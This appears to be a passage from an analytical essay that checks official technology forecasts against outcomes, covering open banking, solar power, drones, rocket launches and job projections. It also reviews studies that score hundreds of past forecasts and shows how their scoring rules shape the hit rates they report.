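Defenders of the early forecasts can argue that open banking will reach the predicted level of use, but later than expected. The share of customers using it roughly tripled between March 2021 and March 2025, and payments rose from 68 million in 2022 to 130 million in 2023. PwC had warned that a slow start was possible. Banks began issuing contactless cards in 2007, but few people used them until 2015. By 2018, about 40% of card payments were contactless. If open banking followed the same timetable from its launch in 2018, it would take off around 2026. However, all three of PwC's scenarios had open banking reaching 50% of adults within four years.

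On this reading, the share has still not reached the forecast 60%, almost three years after it was due to. It was one in five in March 2025. If it grows by 40% a year from there, it will reach 60% around the middle of 2028. If it instead keeps rising by about six percentage points a year, as it did between January 2024 and March 2025, it will take until late 2031.

Both dates assume that growth will not level off, but payments already show signs of slowing. They grew by 70% in the year to March 2025 but by only 16% in the following ten months, an annual rate of about 20%. That period ended in January, a busy month for tax payments, so the underlying growth may be slower still.

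Calling PwC's forecast late is more accurate for the number of users than for how they use open banking. PwC expected the most revenue from money management tools, at £2.4 billion, and cheaper alternatives to bank overdrafts, at £2.1 billion. It expected price comparison to grow fastest. In practice, people have mostly made single payments, such as paying taxes, topping up digital wallets and paying off credit cards. Open Banking Limited reported in 2023 that several budgeting apps had closed because it was "extremely hard to create a sustainable financial model", even though consumers valued them. Only three of the 159 regulated firms with live services in December 2022 focused on helping customers switch provider.

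There are economic reasons to doubt that time alone will fix this. Oxera, an economics consultancy, points out in *The (unmet) potential of Open Banking* that banks have little commercial reason to improve the service beyond the legal minimum, and that the rules on who pays for fraud don't balance convenience against security. Several firms also have to cooperate to deliver what the customer sees as one product. Computer Weekly quotes Ron Kalifa, who wrote a government-commissioned review of UK fintech in 2021, as warning that the country had "laid the rail track, but hesitated to run the trains".

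It is therefore fair to call open banking payments late. The services that PwC expected to earn most of the money are better described as absent so far, except for accounting software for small firms, where open banking caught on early.

### The £43 billion forecast

EY prepared the newest forecast for Open Banking Limited. EY estimates that open banking is already worth £2 billion a year and could be worth £7.4 billion a year after five years and £43 billion a year at full adoption. The £43 billion can't be checked against results because EY gives no date for full adoption. The £7.4 billion has a date, but EY calls it a scenario.

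Earlier estimates were lower. The press sheet from around 2019 quotes an increase in GDP of £1 billion a year. In the same year, *Consumer Priorities for Open Banking*, by Reynolds, Chidley and colleagues, the consumer and small-business representatives at OBIE, put the possible gain at £18 billion a year, including £12 billion for individuals. EY's estimate of today's benefit is about a ninth of the £18 billion.

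EY reached its £43 billion estimate by adding up the largest possible gain from each use. For bookkeeping, it assumed that every small business owner would save one hour a week. At the national living wage of £12.71 an hour, that is £661 a year each, or £3.6 billion for 5.5 million businesses. For forgotten subscriptions, it took an outside estimate of £668 million a year and assumed that people would cancel all of them.

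Some of the items are not gains to the economy. EY counts £1.5 billion of tax that savers could avoid by moving money into tax-free accounts, but the Treasury would lose that amount. Online shops would save £1.6 billion by paying 1% instead of 1.5% to process payments, but card companies would lose much of that as income. Moving a quarter of the £610 billion that people hold in cash savings into investments would earn £5.9 billion more a year, if investments return 6% and savings accounts 2.11%. The higher return partly compensates for the risk of losing money, which EY doesn't subtract.

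The estimate for small-business lending repeats what seems to be the mistake behind India's $584 billion. EY assumed that better data would let 14% of rejected applicants borrow an average of £14,000 each, and counted the full £570 million of new loans as the benefit. But the businesses would have to repay the loans, so their gain is only the profit they make with the money after interest.

EY's estimate for the current year also depends on assumptions. No public data show how many people use open banking for each purpose, so EY estimated adoption and described the result as directional. About £1.4 billion of the £2 billion comes from accounting and invoicing. The estimated current benefit for bookkeeping is 23% of the maximum, which is plausible given that 18% of small firms were active users in January 2024. But nobody has measured whether those firms save an hour a week, or whether they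 would have saved it anyway with older accounting software.

A proper test would first need published counts of the distinct people and firms using each service, separate from the number of connections. Researchers could then compare the hours that similar small firms spend on bookkeeping with and without a bank feed, as the broadband evaluators compared places with and without new networks. One of EY's projections could be checked without a survey. EY estimates that automatic recurring payments save billers nothing today but would save them £78 million a year in its five-year scenario. It assumes a saving of 0.1%, so about £78 billion of household and personal bills a year would have to move from direct debits and cards to open banking.

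## Which technologies did official forecasters underestimate?

Energy agencies kept underestimating solar power for years. By contrast, official forecasts for biotechnology, nanotechnology, broadband and fintech were mostly too high, at least on narrow measures of the outcome.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its solar projections are easy to check because they concern a physical quantity, the gigawatts (GW) of panels installed worldwide. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though a gigawatt of panels produces that much only in strong sun.

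### Solar projections and outcomes

In 2000 the IEA expected the world to have 18 GW of solar panels by 2020, according to a feature that Energy Bulletin republished. The actual total was more than 700 GW. The IEA's outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1–5 GW of solar in 2015, but it added 50 GW, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) by Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit.

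The solar market was far larger by 2018, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) still expected it to stop growing. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that yearly additions in the IEA's main scenario declined steadily, to 90 GW by 2035. The world had about 400 GW at the end of 2017 and had added just under 100 GW that year. Even at that pace, the total would have reached at most 1,200 GW by the end of 2025. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted almost 1,900 GW at the end of 2024, and the total passed 2,000 GW during 2025.

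| IEA outlook | Projection | Outcome | Projection ÷ outcome | Signed log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | Over 700 GW | 0.03 | −3.7 |
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW | 0.02–0.1 | −3.9 to −2.3 |
| 2018 | At most 1,200 GW in total by 2025, implied | Over 2,000 GW | Under 0.6 | Below −0.5 |

Counts of solar capacity differ by about a fifth, depending on whether statisticians measure the capacity of the panels or of their connection to the grid, but that is too little to affect these results. Percentage error would understate the misses, because no forecast can be more than 100% too low, and the 2000 projection was 97% too low. On the log scale, that projection missed by almost as much as the trillion-dollar nanotechnology forecast, which was too high when judged by sales of nanomaterials.

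The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, also underestimated wind and solar generation. Both have exceeded its main projections since the 2010s, according to the *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), its review of its own record.

### Why the projections stayed low

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra draws a well-known graph that compares each IEA outlook with actual solar installations. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey points out that the IEA's projections keep yearly installations at about their current level. Each new edition starts from a higher point, to match the latest data, but the projection is flat again from there.

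In a hypothetical market with 40 GW installed and 10 GW added in the latest year, constant yearly additions would bring the total to 140 GW after ten years. If additions instead grew by 30% a year, the total would be about 590 GW. A forecaster who updated the figures after five years of that growth, but still assumed constant additions, would start from 158 GW, add 37 GW a year, and project 343 GW for the same end date. That is much closer but still far too low. Unearthed counted at least 15 consecutive IEA outlooks with this flaw. Because they share one assumption, they are closer to a single repeated mistake than to fifteen independent ones.

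Energy models mostly add whichever technology looks cheapest, so their forecasts depend on their cost assumptions. Costs also fall as manufacturers gain experience, so a model that projects too few solar panels may miss some of the savings that would have raised its projection. The decline in solar costs is still hard to model. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), a statistical model overestimated solar costs in every country shown, even though it was being compared with data used to build it.

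Interest rates have a large effect too, because nearly all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start. A developer who borrows $1,000 for 25 years repays $86 a year at 7% interest and $57 at 3%, a third less. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that a major update to the IEA's financing assumptions in 2020 significantly raised its outlook for wind and solar.

Policy assumptions also held the projections down. The EIA's main case, long called the Reference case, assumes that laws stay the same and that tax credits expire on schedule. Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times, and each extension made the earlier projections too low. The IEA's main scenario in 2018 also included policies that governments had announced but not yet carried out, so the assumption of unchanged law explains less of its error.

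Extending solar's past growth rate would have produced forecasts that were too high. As an illustration, *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended a 30-year trend of 42.5% annual growth and calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That figure will be far too high, because solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. Actual growth was faster than constant annual additions would imply, but slower than a constant growth rate would.

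### The agencies' reply

Both agencies say these numbers were never predictions. The EIA describes its projections as "not statements of what will happen", and the IEA presents its outlook as a set of scenarios. EIA's *AEO2025 narrative* (2025) explains that the Reference case leaves the law unchanged because analysts need a fixed point of comparison to see what a new policy would do. Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* (2026) notes that the EIA renamed it the "Counterfactual Baseline" in 2026, which makes its purpose clearer.

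The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has a good reason to publish projections in which a tax credit expires, because a member of Congress needs one to see the effect of extending the credit. Scoring such a projection as the EIA's best guess would be as unfair as scoring a target as a forecast.

But the defence covers only errors that come from policy. The EIA partly attributes its low solar projections to rapid cost declines and plants that ran closer to full capacity than expected. An agency can misjudge these aspects of the technology whatever it assumes about the law. The IEA also called its outlook the world's "most authoritative source" of energy projections (pv magazine, *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth?*, 2020), so readers had some reason to treat its main scenario as what it expected to happen.

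The IEA also publishes short-term figures that it does call forecasts, and at least one of these was also too low. According to Carbon Brief, the IEA's May 2021 forecast of renewable additions for that year was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier. The agency had expected the pandemic to disrupt construction badly, but the effects were largely over after the first quarter of 2020.

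The IEA now expects much more from solar. Its executive director says in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* that solar will provide about 80% of the growth in renewable capacity over five years.

### Drones: too high on one count, too low on another

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and licenses commercial rocket launches, has a more mixed record. In one of its first drone forecasts, in 2016, it expected companies to buy 2.7 million commercial drones in 2020, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast* (2016). Owners registered about 94,000 that year, so the forecast was far too high even if many buyers never registered.

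The same FAA report included a much more accurate fleet forecast, made with the analyst firm Teal Group. Aviation Today (2016) gives the forecast as 542,500 drones in 2020. That must mean commercial drones, since hobbyists already had about twice as many by the end of 2016. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), owners had registered 488,000 commercial drones by the end of 2020, so the forecast was 11% too high.

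In 2017 the FAA switched from forecasting drone sales to forecasting the number of drones in operation. It told McNabb (2019, *The FAA's Aerospace Forecast is Out*) that regulators needed this number more. For years, however, it counted every drone ever registered, including those since lost, broken or thrown away. Registrations last three years, so the FAA could estimate how many drones were still active only after the first large batch expired in December 2020.

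| Forecast | Forecast figure | Registered by that year | Forecast ÷ registered | Active that year | Forecast ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby drones in 2021, made in 2017 | 3.5 million | 1.58 million | 2.2 | 0.61 million | 5.8 |
| Commercial drones in 2021, made in 2017 | 442,000 | 622,000 | 0.7 | 328,000 | 1.3 |
| Commercial drones in 2018, made in 2018 | 158,900 | 277,000 | 0.6 | – | – |
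| Commercial drones in 2025, made in 2021 | 835,000 | 1,074,000 | 0.8 | 425,000 | 2.0 |

The 2017 forecasts are from State Aviation Journal's *FAA Forecasts Continued Growth in Air Travel*, the 2021 outcomes are from the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022), and the 2025 outcomes are from the FAA (2026). The hobby figures are estimates because hobbyists register themselves, not each aircraft.

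The FAA's early commercial drone forecasts relied on new registrations, so the fairest comparison is with registrations. All three commercial forecasts in the table were too low on that measure. But the FAA's 2021 commercial forecast for 2025 was twice the number of commercial drones with a valid registration, a count closer to what a regulator wants to know. The hobby forecast was much too high on both measures, even though it appeared in the same report as one of the low commercial forecasts.

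ENR's *FAA Predicts Surge in Commercial Drones* gives the FAA's 2017 forecast range for commercial drones in 2021 as 238,000 to 1.6 million. Both outcomes are inside that range, but it wouldn't have helped planners much because the upper end is almost seven times the lower.

### Rocket launches: first too high, then too low

A 2017 study by Nathan Boll, Michael Sloan and Erika Solem of George Washington University was the first to compare the FAA's commercial launch forecasts, from 1995 onwards, with actual launches (described in New Space Economy's *FAA's Problem of Overestimated Launch Demand Forecasts, 1995–2017*, 2026). It covered only launches open to international competition. Even the forecast for the year of publication was too high every year from 1998 to 2015, by about 40% on average.

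The forecasts relied heavily on launch companies' stated plans. Rockets launch late far more often than early, so adding up the plans overestimates the total. Boll and colleagues suggested correcting each forecast by the average size of past errors, which would have lowered the 2017 forecast from 40 launches to between 20 and 27.

The FAA's newer series counts all licensed launches and returns to Earth, so it isn't comparable with the previously studied series. The table takes the 2025 outcome from the FAA's *Commercial Space* (2026) and the other outcomes and the forecast ranges from *Commercial Space* (2025).

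| Fiscal year | Forecast range | Outcome | Outcome relative to range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22–25 | 14 | Below |
| 2016 | 25–29 | 17 | Below |
| 2017 | 17–26 | 22 | Inside |
| 2018 | 17–38 | 35 | Inside |
| 2019 | 33–44 | 32 | Below |
| 2020 | 34–46 | 33 | Below |
| 2021 | 36–44 | 64 | Above |
| 2022 | 52–73 | 74 | Above |
| 2023 | 61–94 | 113 | Above |
| 2024 | 134–156 | 148 | Inside |
| 2025 | 174–183 | 204 | Above |

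SpaceNews (2023) gives a lower range for 2022, 45–68, which makes that miss slightly worse.

The FAA has hardly changed its method and still builds the forecast from operators' plans, but the industry has changed. In 2025 SpaceX carried out 161 of the 195 licensed launches, and more than two-thirds of all missions launched satellites for large constellations such as its own Starlink network. The forecast total is too high when many companies have plans and most of them slip, but it can be too low when one company flies most of the missions and speeds up.

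Earlier forecasts were sometimes more accurate than later ones. In 2019 the FAA projected 56 operations for 2021, much closer to the actual 64 than its later range of 36–44.

### Agencies that check their own work

The EIA's review is the most detailed and covers far more than solar. The EIA also underestimated American oil and gas production, because companies learned to extract more from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock with high-pressure fluid. In some years, gas production exceeded even the EIA's scenario for unusually rapid development. The outcome for British broadband also fell outside the forecasters' range.

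The EIA overestimated total US energy use and coal use, but its projections of nuclear generation were fairly close. It assumed that laws would not change, whereas new laws tended to save energy and support renewables. This contributed to its overestimates of energy use and its underestimates of renewables.

Earlier editions of the review included tables of the percentage errors for the main projections. The 2026 edition replaced them with charts and a data file that covers most cases since 2005. Outsiders can now test more of the EIA's work, but they have to calculate the errors themselves.

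The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead and later compares the accuracy of its projections with that of a naive model. For occupations, the naive model assumes that each one keeps its share of all jobs. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* covers 2014 to 2024. BLS correctly projected whether a group of occupations would grow or shrink 86% of the time. Its projections were more accurate than the naive model's for 475 detailed occupations and less accurate for 345. BLS projected average growth of 6.5%, but actual growth was 12.9%.

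BLS correctly forecast that computing's share of jobs would rise but underestimated the increase. Its error for the computer and mathematical group's share was 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for the naive model, which suggests that it anticipated only about a quarter of the gain. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which BLS projected 23% growth in data scientist jobs and they grew by 553%, to about five times the number forecast. Heppner estimates that BLS has historically underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

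BLS did less well on industries, correctly predicting whether employment would rise or fall in 69% of major sectors. According to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*, BLS expected the information sector, which includes software publishing and telecoms, to lose jobs, but the sector gained them. It also projected 924,000 mining jobs, when there were actually 586,000. Mining includes oil and gas, so the better drilling techniques that led the EIA to underestimate production may also explain why BLS overestimated mining jobs.

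The FAA's one-year drone forecasts for 2020 and 2021 were off by about 4–5%, much less than its four-year forecasts. One-year forecasts of registered drones are fairly easy because most of the drones that will be on the register next year are already registered. The FAA reports the previous year's error in its drone chapter, and its latest forecast has an appendix on accuracy.

### What separates these forecasts from promotional totals

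The definitions behind these projections either stayed fixed or changed in ways that can be traced. A gigawatt meant the same thing in 2025 as in 2000, whereas the NSF changed how it described its trillion dollars. The FAA also changed what its drone figures counted, but it published enough data to compare the old and new measures.

The agencies also repeat their projections, usually every year, and either collect the outcome data themselves or take it from regular statistics. The Commission published its €100 billion biotechnology forecast once and did not return to it in its 2007 review. Anyone can check the FAA's launch forecast for 2025 by counting the licensed launches and returns to Earth.

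Neither the EIA nor the BLS is responsible for promoting the technologies it projects. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) states that, by law, the agency's forecasts do not need approval from any other official. But neutrality doesn't protect an agency from politics. In the *DOE Statement on EIA Annual Energy Outlook* (2025), a spokesperson for the Department of Energy, the EIA's parent department, said the agency's projections reflected "the disastrous path for American energy production" under the previous president. Latitude Media's *EIA long-awaited annual report released under difficult circumstances* reported that the same edition lacked its usual charts and analysis, which a former head of the agency attributed to upheaval across the federal government. The EIA had also skipped the 2024 edition to improve its model.

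A stable unit, a yearly schedule and good data don't make a forecast accurate. The IEA had all three, and its solar projections were still among the worst misses on record. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that BLS had projected broad trends fairly well but that its accuracy had not improved over time. These practices do make errors visible, so users can correct for them. A planner who knew that IEA solar projections always ran low could have raised them, but no one can correct a forecast of market size in this way if the market has never been measured.

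### How lists of failures mislead

The IEA's solar forecasts are a famous case because the error was large and easy to show on a graph. Its other projections get less attention. A journal study of all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand had largely been accurate, so the solar error in Hoekstra's graph does not represent the IEA's whole record.

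Similarly, an article about the worst job forecasts would naturally begin with data scientists, one of 820 occupations in the BLS comparison. It would be accurate about data scientists but give a poor idea of how well BLS forecasts a typical occupation.

Choosing cases by outcome can also make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose a forecaster predicts sales of 10 for each of 100 new technologies, and half reach 20 while half reach 5. Every forecast is off by a factor of two, equally often in each direction, so the forecaster has no overall bias in proportional terms. But a historian of great inventions would study the 50 that reached 20 and conclude that officials lack imagination, while a critic of hype would study the other 50 and conclude that officials exaggerate.

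Official forecasts were too low for solar, wind and shale gas, and too high for biotechnology, nanotechnology and open banking. People remember these cases partly because the forecasts were so wrong, so the cases don't show how often official forecasts are wrong or in which direction they usually err. A fair sample requires a rule for choosing cases that is set before looking at the outcomes, and the large statistical studies of technology forecasts are designed to work this way.

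The choice of start and end years can make even a complete series of forecasts misleading. The FAA's launch forecasts were too high in four of the six years from 2015 to 2020 and never too low, then too low in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025 and never too high.

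## What do studies that score hundreds of technology forecasts find?

Several research teams have collected every checkable forecast from a set of documents, rather than hand-picking cases, and then looked up what happened. Most of these forecasts give a year by which something will exist or happen, so the teams usually report a hit rate, the share that came true on time.

The US Department of Defense paid the Tauri Group, a consultancy, to carry out the largest of these efforts because it wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports the results of the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 2000 for 2020 had to happen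 between 2014 and 2026.

Kott and Perconti, who scored military forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), give the hit rates from that round as 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Fye et al. tested nine features of the forecasts, and only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts that used numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion. Expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened, so Fye et al. concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better at predicting when. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

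A second round in 2012 was much larger. According to New Space Economy, analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again the most accurate, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Six of the eight forecasting methods were significantly better than random guessing. The analysts tried and failed to predict from a forecast's features whether it would be right, so readers can't use these results to pick out good forecasts in advance.

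### Forecasts of ten years or more

Mullins (2018) applied the same method to long-range forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The organisation's staff chose 17 documents from governments, industry bodies and analysts, including a 1964 report from RAND, two NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. Mullins used 16 of them because one contained only other people's forecasts. The team could verify 435 of the 761 assessable forecasts in these documents.

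About 35% of the verified forecasts succeeded, including 47 of 128 for technology and 56 of 135 for population, but only 17 of 91 for the economy, the worst of the six subjects. The overall hit rate would be 20% if all the unverified forecasts failed and 63% if they all succeeded. The true figure is probably below 35%, since a technology that never appears leaves less evidence than one that does.

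Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that forecasts look 1 to 36 years ahead and that the event is equally likely in any of 59 years. Expert opinion succeeded less often, in 10 of 58 cases (17%), although Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing. The statistical test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method is better.

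The hit rate hardly changed with the horizon. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The 30% rule gives longer forecasts a wider window, six years for a ten-year forecast and eighteen for a thirty-year one, which would explain why these rates don't show the earlier drop to 14%. On Mullins's assumptions, a guess would succeed about 10% of the time at ten years and about 31% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts were much better than guessing, and the very long ones probably only slightly better.

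Mullins also found that events came early about as often as late. This covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis whose events happened. Some of the other 187 described conditions in a given year, such as a region's share of the world's population, and couldn't arrive late. But many of the rest are overdue, and counting them would make the errors lean towards optimism. The finding by Fye et al. that errors are symmetric probably has the same weakness, because the same firm used the same method.

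This sample also doesn't support the conclusion that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts came true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends. This is a weak test of experts because nearly all their forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report. The trend forecasts came mostly from a NASA study and UN projections of city populations, so the gap may partly reflect differences in subject matter.

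Some of the RAND experts' forecasts are also hard to interpret. They expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins's team assumed it had misunderstood such statements. Expert forecasts that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted on average, and such misreadings may explain part of that gap.

### Why computing was easier to forecast

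In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists rated these forecasts and judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% were correct in computing and communications, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50%. The fields averaged only eleven forecasts each, so the 80% could mean nine correct forecasts out of eleven. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the same book and counted 12 successes, also fewer than half.

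Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities rising in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers, robots and autonomous machines were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain the difference from their data.

Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military forecasts. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each one between 0 and 1. A statement counted as entirely true if a technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use by 2020. The average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for the 38 statements about sensing, communications, command and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection.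 Statements about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons for use against visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

Several of their choices raise the scores. They removed caveats, so "X is possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available", but they also excluded statements too vague to assess. Their list includes some pairs of opposing forecasts, such as that electromagnetic guns would and would not be available on aircraft, so one forecast in each pair was almost certain to be right. They also published in 2018, two years before the forecasts came due. These objections apply less to the gap between information and physical technologies, because the same rules were used for both groups.

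Kott and Perconti concede a larger limitation, that they did not count technologies that appeared without being forecast. A forecaster who makes ten safe predictions and misses the most important weapon of the period would get a perfect score.

### Japan's experts, twenty years later

Japan has the longest record of official technology forecasts that have later been checked. About every five years since 1971, the government has used a Delphi survey to ask experts when they expect hundreds of developments to happen. The fifth survey, published in 1992, included a review of the first, and later surveys have also reviewed earlier ones. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), by a researcher at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which runs the surveys, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five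 surveys had at least partly come true by around 2009.

*科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), shows how the topics in each science and technology forecast survey stood roughly twenty years later.

| Survey | Topics in the survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
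| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell by almost two-thirds, while the combined share of fully and partly realised topics stayed near 70% after 1977. The institute partly attributes the fall to a change in the questions. Topics about the widespread use of a technology rose from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. Social conditions affect how widely people use a technology, so reviewers found these topics hard to judge and often marked them as partly realised.

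Reviewers were sometimes generous with partial credit. In 1992, experts expected artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process by 2017, and reviewers marked this as partly realised in 2009. They gave the same mark to a topic about human efforts helping to balance the earth's heat budget.

Yokoo didn't compare predicted and actual dates across the surveys, because the year in which a topic came true is often hard to pin down. The 70% is therefore a poor measure of timing, but forecasts for individual topics have been both too early and too late. In 1977 experts expected methods to prevent the spread of cancer within the body by 1993. Later surveys still put the goal about fifteen years away, with the 1992 survey giving two dates, 2007 and 2011, and the ninth survey, in 2009–2010, expecting a drug by 2023.

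Other advances in biology came sooner than expected. Experts in the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015, shortly before scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Experts in the 1992 survey expected 46 life science topics to be realised after 2010, but reviewers found 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Yokoo points out that a Delphi survey reports the median answer, which can hide the views of the few experts who see a breakthrough coming.

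The latest full check, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), which NISTEP commissioned from the same institute, covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again finds about 70% realised or partly realised. The topics include 147 that had failed an earlier check. Reviewers looked for press releases and news articles, then asked experts about the unclear cases. They could count a topic as partly realised if its definition was unclear but it had come true to some extent, so vague wording could earn credit. A study by NISTEP's own researchers, 黒木 and 横尾's *科学技術の中長期展望に対する評価* (2023), also examines Delphi topics after twenty years.

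These percentages don't account for topics the surveys left out. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all the surveys for topics that mention AI and found 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. Some relevant topics may have used other words, but Japan's experts seem to have dropped the subject shortly before its fastest growth.

Experts' views of which technologies matter can also change quickly. 小岩井 (2026), a science journalist writing about the twelfth survey, reports that the importance score of a portable sensor for infections rose from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.44 in 2021, during the pandemic. Only one of the five topics rated most important in the twelfth survey, protection against hacking of infrastructure and connected devices, was in the top ten in 2021. Most of the others concern floods and weather. These ratings are useful for setting research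 priorities, but they seem to follow recent events.

Checks elsewhere are less regular. In *The UK technology foresight programme*, Brandes (2009) assessed the experts' estimates from the UK's survey. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) argues that Delphi-type surveys have an advantage over small panels of specialists.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

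Much of the difference between these hit rates comes from the scoring rules. Suppose that in 1990 someone forecast a new weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. This is a complete success under Kott and Perconti's rule, because the weapon existed by 2020, but a failure under the 30% rule, because 2005 falls outside the window of 2011 to 2029.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Result |
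|---|---|---|---|
| Fye et al. | About 300 | Event within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | The same, or within the forecaster's own range | 35% |
| Albright | 100 | Panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50%, but about 80% in computing |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Tested system available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
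| Yokoo | Topics from five surveys | Fully or partly realised by about 2009 | About 70% |

The highest accuracy figures come from studies that give partial credit and don't penalize early arrival. Kott and Perconti's 76% and the 14% from Fye et al. measure different things, although Kott and Perconti treat their figure as much better. They also report that 89% of the statements pointed to promising areas of research, which is an even looser test because research can remain promising for decades without producing anything.

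In most of these studies, the scorers also knew or could easily find out the outcome when they decided what a forecast meant. About 41% of the forecasts that Mullins's team verified needed at least moderate interpretation. The team used a standard dictionary of vague terms, which helped keep its interpretations consistent. A stricter approach would have one group decide what each forecast means and a separate group look up the outcome.

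### Were government forecasts any different?

Fye et al. found that forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as others but needed more interpretation. Success rates were also similar in Mullins's data, at 36% (113 of 310) for forecasts from documents classed as government reports and 32% (39 of 121) for the rest.

The documents behind those averages varied widely in accuracy. NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded in 19 of 28 cases, while the first report of the UN's climate panel succeeded in 4 of 15. The government group also includes the UN and the OECD. Only four of the group's documents came from a national government, the United States, and NASA wrote two of them. Unlike a trade ministry forecasting sales, NASA could make some of its forecasts come true by building the spacecraft.

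The military sample contains even less official material. Four of its five sources are a novel, a magazine article, a think-tank report and a book by an independent analyst. The fifth, which contributed to 14 of the 81 statements, describes a US Army project. These studies therefore give no sign that governments forecast technology worse than others do, but they contain little about the kind of figure ministries use to promote an industry.

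### Predicting the machine and predicting its market

Timing errors in these studies are roughly balanced, but the European Commission's biotechnology forecast was five to six times too high and PwC's forecast of open banking users was about five times too high. The results differ mostly because the studies score whether a capability appears, while a sector total also depends on how many people buy it, at what price, and which products the forecaster counts.

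The difference comes from how the researchers define their subject. Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016), in *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*, quote the Tauri Group's definition of a technology forecast, which, like the National Research Council's, leaves out sales. The US agencies they interviewed mostly wanted forecasts for gathering intelligence, spotting threats and choosing research, where the main concern is what a technology will be able to do.

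Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption because, they argue, it mixes a technology's progress with market and competitive conditions. They recommend that other researchers score readiness instead. Scoring readiness makes sense for weapons, which an army may not buy until it needs them, but a sales forecast has to get market conditions right.

Suppose officials forecast that a medical sensor will reach the market in 2030 and earn £10 billion a year by 2035, from 20 million buyers at £500 each. The sensor arrives on time, so the forecast of its arrival counts as a success in a study of capability. But only 8 million people buy it, at £200 each. Sales are £1.6 billion, so the market forecast is 6.25 times too high, a signed log error of +1.83. Since log errors add, the errors in buyers and price each contribute 0.92 to this total. If analysts instead count the full price of a £5,000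 monitoring service that includes the sensor, the market is £40 billion and the same forecast is four times too low.

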